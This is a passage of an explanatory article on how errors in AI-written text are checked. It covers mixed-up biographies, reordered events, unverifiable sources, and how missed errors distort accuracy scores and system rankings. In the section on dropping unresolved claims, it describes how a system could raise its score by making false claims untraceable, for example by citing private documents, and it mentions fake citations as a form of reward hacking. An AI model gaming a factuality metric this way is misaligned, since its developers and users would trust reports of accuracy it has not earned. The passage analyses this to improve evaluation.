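Chiang and Lee's own experiment concerns false combinations of true facts. They asked Llama 2, a 2023 model, for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two people with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Every fact in the biography is true of one of them, so its FActScore is 100%, but a reader would wrongly believe that the swimmer died in his thirties.

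To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 people each. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the name, often about different people, and told it to write a biography from them. Three hired annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models, using a list of atomic facts and the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name.

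The researchers calculated two scores from the annotators' labels. For FActScore, a fact counts as supported if any of the pages supports it. For the new score, D-FActScore, the annotators first decided how many people the paragraph *appears* to describe and matched each of them to one page. A fact then counts as supported only if the page for the person it is attributed to supports it.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text appears to describe | People whose facts it contains |
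|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored about three points higher than Tulu on FActScore but about five points lower on D-FActScore. Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages, so its individual facts were more often right, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name.

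Both columns come from human labels on the same paragraphs, so the difference is due to the rule for counting a fact, not the annotators' skill. The annotators also agreed closely on how many people a paragraph appeared to describe. This suggests that people can recognize a false combination when asked about it. It doesn't show that they would notice one unprompted, because these annotators had all the namesakes' pages in front of them. The researchers chose only ambiguous names, so the gaps would be smaller for ordinary biographies.

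An automatic version of D-FActScore was more lenient than the human annotators. GPT-3.5 grouped the facts by person, and ChatGPT checked each group against one page. For Llama, FActScore and D-FActScore differed by 9 points when scored automatically and by 16 when scored from human labels. GPT-3.5 counted the people in each paragraph almost as well as the annotators did, so most of the leniency probably came from the later steps.

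### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested false order with a benchmark called MontageLie. It contains 1,303 TV series transcripts and book passages, each with a correct summary. These source texts average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

To make a false version, GPT-4o-mini split the correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time, under instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. In the researchers' example, Mike's violence came before a breakup and Amy's outing with John. The false version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to be to blame for provoking the violence.

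Each summary has four false versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. The easiest versions to detect reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverse 5% to 15%.

The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well automatic checkers separate correct summaries from false ones. AUC is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing has 50%.

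| Automatic checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than chance at telling correct summaries from false ones. It gave both high scores, as expected from the formula. The same model did better when it compared the whole summary with the source, but its average was still much closer to chance than to perfect.

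GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so the 64.2% is weak evidence of what current models can do. Among the Qwen3 models in the same test, AUC for reading the whole text rose from 50.9% for the smallest to 63.5% for the largest, and today's best models might do much better. The result for FActScore is less likely to improve with a stronger model, because a checker that judges one fact at a time can't assess the order if the facts don't mention it.

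Unlike the automatic tests, MontageLie's human check was meant to validate the dataset. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, compared 200 of the false summaries with the correct ones. They confirmed that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the difficulty, and that the core events were intact in 98% to 100%. This shows that the false summaries are mostly what they were supposed to be, but not that raters would catch the errors, because the annotators had a correct summary next to each false one and only had to say whether the meaning differed. A rater of AI-written text would have to work out the order of events from the source, which is about 16 times as long as the summary.

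MontageLie also uses deliberate errors, so it cannot show how often AI systems put events in the wrong order. Chiang and Lee's biographies are better evidence of the mistakes models make without being told to, although they cover only one kind.

### Adding context to each fact

One repair is to keep the short facts but add enough context to identify who or what each one is about. Gunjal and Durrett call the result a molecular fact, which should have one clear meaning on its own and as little extra information as possible. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo first names the main subject of a claim and checks whether it can identify others with the same name. If it can, it chooses a type of detail that distinguishes them, such as profession or birth year, and adds that detail to the claim.

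They tested this with an automatic checker on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. The table also shows a simpler prompt that just tells the model to add context.

| Form of the claims | Accuracy | Unsupported claims recognized | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| Simple added context | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |

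Molecular facts helped most with claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the checker still accepted more than 60% of them. Simple added context had the best overall accuracy because most of the claims were supported.

Added context can also make errors harder to locate. In the test with artificial evidence, the researchers checked the results by hand and judged that between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims contained so much added context that a failed check might not show which part was wrong. That is up to about three claims in an answer with 30.

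Specifying who is meant might have exposed the mix-up over Dick Hanley, but it would not help with the hospital admissions. "Hospital admissions among patients on the new drug fell by a third" is more specific than before, but it still doesn't include a reason.

### Checking the order

Another repair is to score the order separately. Zheng and colleagues do this with DoveScore, which divides the facts into events and descriptions. A language model checks each fact and then sorts the supported events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the summary does. The order score falls with each pair that the two lists put in opposite orders:

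order score = 1 − reversed pairs ÷ all pairs

If E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions it supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events, then

DoveScore = α × E × order score + (1 − α) × D

Suppose a summary contains one description and three events: Mike's violence, the breakup and Amy's outing, in that order. A false version puts the outing first. All four facts are still supported, so the score from atomic facts is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are reversed, so the order score is 1/3 and DoveScore is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

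With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.3% on MontageLie, almost 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model reading the whole text. On the hardest versions, DoveScore did slightly worse than the model reading the whole text (57.9% against 58.6%).

The formula may be part of the problem, because it counts all reversed pairs equally, however much they matter. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by only about 2%, even if the swap changes who started a fight. The model that sorts the events can easily make mistakes of that size, and the researchers single out sorting as the part that most needs further work. Sorting is difficult partly because a text can tell events out of order without saying anything false, as in a flashback.

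An answer can also put events in the right order and be wrong about what caused them. If relapses fell first and admissions fell later for an unrelated reason, an answer that says "relapses fell, therefore admissions fell" isn't penalized for the false "therefore", because the order is correct.

### Checking the links

A checker that links facts to each other might catch a false "therefore" between them. FactReasoner, by Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), uses "probabilistic reasoning" to check facts. It links each fact to passages of evidence and, in its fullest version, the passages to each other, but it doesn't link one fact to another.

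In one FactReasoner example, a passage supports a fact with a probability of 0.8, and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. FactReasoner combines these into a probability of 0.32 that the fact is true. A third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59. This is useful when sources disagree, but for the drug answer, FactReasoner would retrieve passages about hospital admissions and would not check whether the fall in admissions follows from the fall in relapses.

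On 157 human-labeled biographies, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83 and FActScore reached 0.73, both with the same Llama model. Most of the improvement came from checking each fact against the passages found for every fact, while links between passages added almost nothing.

The number of model calls grows quickly. For n facts and m different passages, Marinescu and colleagues give roughly n calls for an ordinary checker, n × m for FactReasoner without links between passages, and n × m + m² with those links. The biographies average 31 facts. With three passages per fact and no duplicates, there would be 93 passages, so the three methods would need about 31, 2,900 and 11,500 calls.

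Reasoning is hard to check mainly because a conclusion often depends on several facts together and on assumptions that the answer doesn't state. The claim about admissions, for example, assumes that admissions fall in proportion to relapses. The number of calls is a smaller obstacle, since comparing every fact with every other would add only 930 (31 × 30).

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, take a more direct approach. Their system writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause or sequence. The claim about admissions could become

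(hospital admissions, fell by, a third), with the qualifier (cause: fewer relapses)

The main fact and each qualifier in a claim count as separate units, with repeats counted once. The score is the share of units that the evidence supports. If a claim gives the wrong cause for a real fall in admissions, it scores one out of two, and the checker can report that the cause is wrong.

On the same 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, which uses whole sentences, and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses facts of the same form but without qualifiers. The improvement is small, and the test doesn't show how many false causes or sequences TriQua catches. TriQua also can't represent a chain of several steps, because its qualifiers can describe only the main fact and not each other.

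Logic software can check longer chains of reasoning. A language model translates a claim into formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Kekatos and colleagues describe a system for financial claims, VeriFin, that accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. But they warn that the solver checks only the formulas. If the model mistranslates the sentence, the result is a valid proof of something else, which can be more convincing than an ordinary wrong answer. Logic software is also best suited to arithmetic. To test the claim about admissions, someone would first have to supply a formula for how admissions depend on relapses, which is the point in dispute.

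### Leaving the text whole

A simple way to preserve the reasoning is to split the text into larger pieces or not split it at all. In the MontageLie test, AlignScore, which checks sentences, did somewhat better than FActScore, which checks atomic facts. The two also use different models, so the size of the pieces may not be the only reason. Even a full sentence can be too small to contain the reasoning. For example, "Hospital admissions therefore fell by a third" includes the "therefore", but the stated reason for the fall is in the previous sentence.

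Liu and colleagues used two open models from 2026 to compare splitting short claims with leaving them whole. Each claim came with its evidence. The table gives F1 for the automatic verdicts.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, no splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Checking the whole claim worked best overall with both models. TriQua came close with the larger model and was about one point ahead on CoverBench, the part of the test designed for complex claims.

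Splitting probably does worse here because rejecting one piece can mean rejecting the whole claim. If a checker wrongly rejects each correct piece 5% of the time, independently, it will reject a correct claim with three pieces 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors that TriQua made with the smaller model and found that the two main causes were excessive strictness and mistakes or ambiguities in the benchmark's labels. Because of the label problems, TriQua lost some points for verdicts that may have been right.

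The comparison favours whole claims, because they were short and no one had to search for evidence. With a long answer, targeted searches and the need to locate errors still favour splitting. Kekatos and colleagues describe the evidence on whether splitting helps automatic checkers as mixed. They also found no published criterion for when a claim can be split without changing whether it is true. (They mention a 2026 benchmark, LoReFact, that separates the truth of a claim's content from the truth of its logical structure, which could make such comparisons easier.)

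A developer could combine the two approaches by checking facts separately to find ordinary errors, then having a model or a rater read the whole answer to check its reasoning. This adds one reading per answer, which is far less work than comparing every fact with every passage.

### Human raters and lists of claims

None of the studies named here tests whether a list of claims makes human raters better or worse at finding inference errors. Most of the results on splitting in this section come from automatic checkers, and people may behave differently. A rater who has read the whole answer may remember the "therefore" when they get to the claim about hospital admissions, but a checker that receives one fact at a time has no access to it.

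Still, a list may lead raters to miss more of these errors, because it directs attention to one statement at a time and a rater who has confirmed every item may feel that the job is done. Chiang and Lee's annotators could mark the facts about two men as correct because the rule for FActScore required it. Reading the whole text doesn't guarantee that raters will catch such errors either, since Thomson and Reiter's raters often overlooked context errors in complete reports. Huang and colleagues seeded each error in a single sentence, so their study provides little evidence about links between sentences.

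A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether a list of claims helps or hinders raters in finding faulty reasoning. Researchers could take answers in which every fact is true, change some of the stated causes or the order of events, and give one group of raters the full text, another a list of claims, and a third both. They could then compare the share of planted errors that each group marked, and include some unaltered answers to measure how often raters object to sound reasoning.

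Raters could also get a second, shorter list of the links between claims. For each "therefore", "because" or "after", the list would show the two claims that the word joins, and raters would check whether a source confirms the connection. The raters in *FECT* already do something similar when they look for evidence that a stated relation holds. The list would still miss links that the answer leaves unstated. For example, many readers of "The drug cuts relapse by a third. Hospital admissions fell by a third" would infer that admissions fell because of the drug, although the answer doesn't say so.

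## Claims with no accessible source

The invented drug answer ends with "The company's internal follow-up shows five years of benefit." Only the company can read that follow-up. A rater's search would return the same results if the follow-up showed no benefit or had never been done.

### Why a search comes back empty

| Reason the rater finds nothing | What the empty search suggests about the claim | What could help |
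|---|---|---|
| The source is behind a paywall | Almost nothing | A subscription |
| The source is private | Little, but the AI system probably couldn't read it either | Asking the owner |
| The source is offline | Almost nothing | A library or archive |
| The source is in another language | Little, since the subject may be well documented elsewhere | A search in that language |
| Someone deleted the source | Little, unless they withdrew it because it was wrong | An archived copy |
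| The event is too recent | Nothing yet | Waiting |
| The source never existed | The claim has lost its stated support, though it may still be true | A search of several catalogues |

If nobody outside the company can read the follow-up, the AI system most likely repeated a public statement about it or made the claim up. A rater who finds no such statement should therefore trust the claim less, even though the follow-up may exist.

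Automatic citation checks often don't distinguish between the reasons a source is inaccessible. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a program opens each web address that an AI research agent cites and scores it 1 if the content loads and 0 if not, so dead links, paywalled articles and sites that block the program all get 0. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation to an official science page that would have earned the best possible source rating, but the government site had shut down. Checks can also accept addresses that are wrong. *ScholarEval* (2025) found that some publishers' sites reported success for addresses that did not lead to the cited paper, so it could report only a lower bound on invalid references.

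A checker can wrongly flag a real source as missing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) covers 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI. An automatic pipeline flagged 939 of them as "phantoms". The paper attributes 78.5% of these flags to errors in reading the citation's text and 16.4% to broken links. The remaining 5.1%, about 48 citations, seemed to refer to works that might not exist.

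In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a language model with web search to judge whether cited works were real. The model labeled 2.74% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable", and at least 23.9% of those judgments mentioned blocked access. Paywalls often prevented it from checking medical citations. When its searches worked badly, the model tended to label real works as fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

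Showing that a source never existed takes far more work than failing to find it. Naboulsi needed some questions that no real citation could answer. For each candidate, a program compared the title with four databases of papers and court cases and rejected it on any partial match. A second program then rejected candidates that were too similar in meaning to a real work. Few raters have time for this, but missing web pages can be checked more quickly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a tool that looks up cited addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A stored copy shows that the page once existed, but the lack of one proves little because the archive is incomplete.

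Raters can also miss evidence in a source that is open to everyone because they look at the wrong part of it. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of a dataset later called AmbiFC. It turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into about 11,000 claims, which human raters checked against Wikipedia one section at a time. An earlier dataset had matched each question to a page that answered it, but raters still labelled about 60% of the sections neutral, meaning they neither supported nor refuted the claim. A rater who saw only one section would usually have found no evidence, even though the answer was on the page.

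### When an empty search counts against a claim

How much an empty search matters depends on how likely the rater was to find a source if the claim were true. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and f the probability of finding a source if it is true. Assume for now that a false claim never turns up a page that supports it. After an empty search,

probability that the claim is true = p(1 − f) ÷ (1 − pf)

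Suppose p is 50%. If the claim is about a large public event and f is 95%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 5%. If the claim is a detail from a specialist field and f is 40%, the probability falls only to about 38%. For the company's internal follow-up, f is close to zero and the probability stays at about 50%, although the rater sees the same empty result in all three cases.

Finding no source is good evidence against a claim about an event that would have left public records, such as an election, a large accident or a court ruling, if the rater searched where those records would be. It is poor evidence against claims about a conversation or an unpublished experiment, which may leave no public record.

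Professional fact-checkers rarely rely on the absence of evidence alone. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses a false claim that COVID-19 vaccine production could kill half a million sharks. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it were true. But nobody publishes an article to say that sharks will *not* be killed for a vaccine, so nothing contradicted the claim before the fact-check. The fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

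Glockner and colleagues then examined how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images. The other 75 divided as follows:

- For 35, the fact-checkers showed that the reasoning behind the claim was wrong, for example because it misread a law.
- For 20, they found evidence that contradicted the claim directly.
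- For 14, they traced the claim to a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article.
- For 5, they relied on the lack of any trusted evidence for the claim.
- For 1, they relied entirely on expert statements.

In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One claim gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers refuted the claim because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency.

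Raters of AI text often can't use this method, because a sentence from a language model may have no identifiable source. Asking the model for one can make matters worse. Naboulsi tested twelve versions of openly available models and found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models with post-training, the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, but not in raw models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. These were mid-sized models, so the result may not apply to the strongest current ones.

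New claims are even harder to check. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a dataset for training and testing automatic checkers. For 69.7% of them, the search results supplied as evidence included a published fact-check or a page that repeated its verdict. The researchers then trained an older language model, BERT, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results. Its F1, averaged over individual claims, was 59.2 when such pages were among the results and 23.0 when they were not. A claim that an AI system has just invented has no fact-check yet, so an automatic checker that does well on old claims may do much worse on it.

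### What the label becomes

Rating schemes differ widely in how they label a claim when the rater finds nothing. Jain and colleagues count "Unsupported" as inaccurate and "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake, so raters who admit they don't know always score zero, but they could be right if they guessed. Raters who were offered a bonus for accuracy had a financial reason to guess.

Huang and colleagues give unresolved claims a label of their own, "inconclusive", but when they score checkers, they merge inconclusive claims with contradicted ones.

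*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes an automatic checker that works in two stages. First, a language model extracts only "verifiable" claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinions, which avoids penalizing a system for sentences that nobody would expect to check. An earlier checker, SAFE, extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" as a claim to verify. Second, another model compares each extracted claim with up to ten Google results and labels it supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers both claims that the results contradict and claims that they don't settle.

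The boundary between the stages isn't always clear. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, adds that verifiable claims should be "verifiable against reliable external sources". On a strict reading, the model would leave out the claim about the company's internal follow-up before anyone searched for it. If the model extracts the claim anyway, it will almost certainly count as unsupported.

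Some researchers drop unresolved claims after the search, and the error rate from Niwa and colleagues' data excludes them. Others remove the label itself, as *MUCH* did with "neutral". Such a label can cause a lot of disagreement. In Thorne and colleagues' data, raters split over whether a section contained evidence or was neutral about five times as often as they split over whether it supported or refuted the claim. The researchers then discarded the 5% of annotations with the most divided verdicts, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but the task look easier than it is.

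### One hundred claims

Suppose raters check 100 claims from an AI system and find that 70 are supported, 10 are refuted and 20 remain unresolved. The system's measured accuracy depends on how the unresolved claims are counted. In the table, S, R and U are the numbers of supported, refuted and unresolved claims.

The last column shows the results of applying the same rules to real human labels. Song and colleagues had three raters judge 320 claims from AI-written text, using only the Google results that came with each claim. The raters found 176 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive.

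| Unresolved claims | Formula | The 100 claims | The 320 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | S ÷ (S + R + U) | 70% | 55% |
| Are dropped | S ÷ (S + R) | 87.5% | 95% |
| Count as right | (S + U) ÷ (S + R + U) | 90% | 97% |

If nothing is known about the 20 unresolved claims, all of them could be false or all could be true, so the text's accuracy is somewhere between 70% and 90%. For the 320 real claims, the range is 55% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether the text was fairly reliable or poor.

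Dropping the unresolved claims assumes that they are true as often as the others, which in the example means that 17.5 of the 20 are true. This is probably too generous, because a rater can usually find more sources for true claims than for invented ones.

Knowing why a search found nothing can narrow the range. If 5 of the 20 claims describe public events that would certainly have left records, a developer can reasonably count those 5 as false, and the range becomes 70% to 85%. The label "unresolved" alone doesn't allow this, so it would help if raters also recorded why they found nothing.

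Many of Song and colleagues' inconclusive claims did not depend on an inaccessible source. Some were too vague, such as a claim about "a systematic review" of nicotine research that did not say which review. For others, the search results omitted part of the claim or didn't confirm how its parts were connected. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the era together. A rater can't settle that from ten short snippets, though a historian might do so quickly.

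### Which errors survive, and who gains

Each of the three rules gives the same score to two systems that both have 70 supported, 10 refuted and 20 unresolved claims, even if their real accuracy differs. One system's unresolved claims might all be true but appear only in specialist journals, which would make its real accuracy 90%, while the other's might all be invented, which would make its real accuracy 70%.

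If unresolved claims count as right, the gold standard lists the second system's 20 inventions as correct, and an automatic checker that flags them is penalized. If raters drop the claims, a checker gets no credit for catching the inventions. If the claims count as wrong, the inventions are marked correctly, but the first system's 20 true statements are also marked as errors, and a checker with access to the right journals is penalized for confirming them.

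Dropping claims that raters cannot check also rewards obscurity. Suppose the second system used to make 70 true claims and 30 false ones that raters could refute, for a score of 70%. If it makes 20 of the false claims impossible to check, for example by attributing them to private documents, its score rises to 87.5% although it is no more accurate. Training a system to raise this score could favour vague or untraceable statements, even if nobody intends it, because they do not lower the score.

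Counting unresolved claims as wrong removes that incentive, but it penalizes correct claims whose evidence is hard to find. The size of the penalty depends on how much evidence the checker can reach. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic checkers on 786 facts from AI-written biographies, comparing them with the majority verdicts of three people who had full internet access. FActScore, which looked at a single Wikipedia page, agreed with the raters on 70.0% of the facts. It rejected a statement in an actor's biography that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The actor's Wikipedia page didn't mention this, but the film's page did. The paper's own checker, BAFE, searches Google for any fact that the Wikipedia page does not support, and it agreed with the raters on 89.3%.

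BAFE still counts a fact as an error if both searches fail, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss specialist sources such as scientific literature. This could affect their main result, that the share of supported facts in GPT-4o's biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and starts to include less reliable ones. That is plausible, but longer biographies probably also contain more obscure details that are true but hard to find, and BAFE would count those as errors too.

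The human audit of VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also suggests that "unsupported" is a weak sign of falsehood, but VeriScore remains in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which studies how to make models' long answers more factual, uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims. The measure combines the share of claims that are supported with a score for how many supported claims an answer contains. A true claim that the search can't confirm lowers the share and adds nothing to the score for the number of supported claims, so a system does better if it leaves the claim out.

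### Pages that copy the claim

The calculations so far assume that raters never find support for a false claim. But a search can turn up a page that repeats the falsehood, and the rater then marks the claim as supported. This error is harder to notice than an unresolved claim because the label looks complete and has a source attached.

Glockner and colleagues examined the search results for 100 false or misleading claims for which their software had found no fact-checks. For 40 of the claims, at least one page offered support. In 35 of these cases, the supporting page was misinformation. The other 5 claims had become true after they were first made, so a rater without a reference date could wrongly label them correct.

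The value of a supporting page depends on how easily false claims acquire one. If c is the probability that a search finds an apparent confirmation of a false claim, then after a successful search

probability that the claim is true = pf ÷ (pf + (1 − p)c)

For the specialist claim with p at 50% and f at 40%, a supporting page would prove the claim if c were zero. If c is 20%, the page raises the probability that the claim is true to only 67%. Finding more pages helps only if they are independent. Five sites that copied the same article provide about as much evidence as one.

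AI-written text could raise c in two ways. A website may publish a model's false statement, and a rater may later find that page while checking another answer that repeats the claim. Or the model may have learned the falsehood from a web page during training, and the rater's search can lead back to that same page. Even a page older than the answer may therefore not be independent of it.

How often either of these happens is unclear. Glockner and colleagues' supporting pages date from before AI-written text was common, and none of the other studies named here counts false claims by AI systems that raters accepted because of copied pages. Researchers could measure this by tracing the sources behind a sample of "supported" labels to the earliest version they can find and checking whether it gives any evidence of its own. Raters could do the same for the most important claims, although it would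 take much longer than confirming that a page contains the right words.

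## How missed errors distort scores and rankings

When raters miss an error, the gold standard labels a false claim "correct", which lowers the measured error rate of the system that made it. This can distort rankings too, because raters are likely to catch a wrong date more often than a faulty inference, and AI systems differ in the kinds of errors they make. A system whose errors are mostly hard to catch can look better than one that makes fewer errors. If raters missed the same share of every kind of error, every system's error rate would shrink in the same proportion, and comparisons between systems would mostly remain valid.

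### The measured error rate

Suppose that each claim contains at most one error. Let e₁ be the share of a system's claims with errors of type 1, e₂ the share with errors of type 2, and so on up to type k. Let s₁ to sₖ be the raters' sensitivity to each type, and f the share of correct claims that they wrongly mark. Then

measured error rate = e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₖsₖ + (1 − e₁ − e₂ − … − eₖ) × f

The products sum to the errors that raters catch, and the last term adds their false alarms. The formula leaves out omissions because no claim contains them.

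The raters' overall sensitivity, S, is the share of all the system's errors that they catch:

S = (e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₖsₖ) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

S is a weighted average whose weights depend on the system being evaluated, so the same raters, working with the same care, can have a high S on one system's claims and a low S on another's.

False alarms push the measured rate up while misses push it down. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the two effects balance for automatic judges, and the same algebra applies to people:

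break-even error rate = f ÷ (f + 1 − S)

When a judge makes mistakes, the error rate it measures is too high if the model's true error rate is below a break-even rate, and too low if it is above. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones, the break-even rate is 25%. If only 5% of a model's answers were wrong, this judge would report an error rate of 13%, and most of the answers it rejected would be correct.

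### Two systems in the wrong order

In this invented example, the raters catch 80% of easy errors, such as wrong dates, and 20% of hard ones, such as false claims about causes. They never mark a correct statement as an error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10% | 5% |
| Hard errors | 2% | 10% |
| **True error rate** | **12%** | **15%** |
| Easy errors caught | 8% | 4% |
| Hard errors caught | 0.4% | 2% |
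| **Measured error rate** | **8.4%** | **6.0%** |
| Overall sensitivity (S) | 70% | 40% |

System B makes more errors than System A, but its measured error rate is lower. A developer who knows that the raters miss some errors can't correct the order by dividing both rates by 0.8. That gives 10.5% for A and 7.5% for B, which widens the gap from 2.4 percentage points to 3.

More data would make matters worse, because these mistakes don't average out in a large sample as random ones do. With 1,000 claims from each system, the gap of 2.4 points is about twice its standard error, so B would barely qualify as the better system on an ordinary significance test. With 10,000 claims, the gap is more than six standard errors.

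If there are no false alarms, each system's true error rate is its measured rate divided by its own S. B is therefore really worse than A whenever

S for B ÷ S for A < measured rate of B ÷ measured rate of A

Here the left side is 0.57 (40% ÷ 70%) and the right side is 0.71 (6.0% ÷ 8.4%). A small difference in sensitivity is enough to overturn a small measured lead. In this example, raters who caught more than half of the hard errors would have ranked the systems correctly.

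False alarms can also make a biased measurement look accurate. Suppose the same raters also mark 5% of correct claims as errors. A's measured rate rises to 12.8% and B's to 10.3%. A developer who knew that A's true rate was 12% would conclude that the raters were about right and trust B's figure, which is almost five points too low.

The formula also applies to one system that improves over time. Suppose an early version has 10% easy errors and 10% hard ones, and a new version has half as many easy errors but just as many hard ones. The true error rate falls by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, but the measured rate falls by 40%, from 10% to 6%. If developers remove easy errors faster than hard ones, measured error rates will exaggerate their progress.

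### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. If raters catch every kind of error with the same probability S, the formula above shrinks to

measured rate = true rate × S + (1 − true rate) × f

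and solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (S − f)

(Papers on LLM judges usually write it in terms of specificity, which is 1 − f. They also often define sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts, so their symbols need care.)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives a recent example of correcting a measured rate for known error rates. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from reviews into similar and not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs with known labels, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the 94 other pairs similar. With those rates, a raw figure of 10% similar pairs would be corrected to about 8%. The paper states that this correction requires both rates to be constant across all the pairs.

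Lee and colleagues state the same condition more formally. For a given true label, the judge must be as likely to give each verdict in the calibration data as in the test data. The share of wrong answers may differ between the two, which is the correction's main advantage over several alternatives. Lee and colleagues consider the condition plausible because developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets. But using the same raters and instructions isn't enough when errors differ in type, because "false" covers both easy and hard errors and the mix changes from system to system.

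For the two invented systems, the correction depends on which errors the developer used to estimate sensitivity:

| Source of the sensitivity estimate | S | Corrected rate, A | Corrected rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors only | 0.8 | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| A's own errors | 0.7 | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Easy and hard errors in equal numbers | 0.5 | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| B's own errors | 0.4 | 21.0% | 15.0% |

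The true rates are 12% and 15%, and no row contains both. Using the same value of S for both measured rates can't fix their order, because the correction is then the same increasing linear function for each, so the higher measured rate stays higher.

Knowing the exact sensitivity to each error type doesn't help much either if the developer has only one measured rate per system. System A's measured 8.4% could come from 10.5% easy errors and no hard ones, or from 42% hard errors and no easy ones. If raters also record the type of each error they mark, the developer can correct each type separately and add up the results. But in 1,000 claims from system A, raters would mark about four hard errors, so the corrected estimate for hard errors would be very rough.

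*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, with automatic judges instead of human raters. It compares how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under each of two judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

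| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

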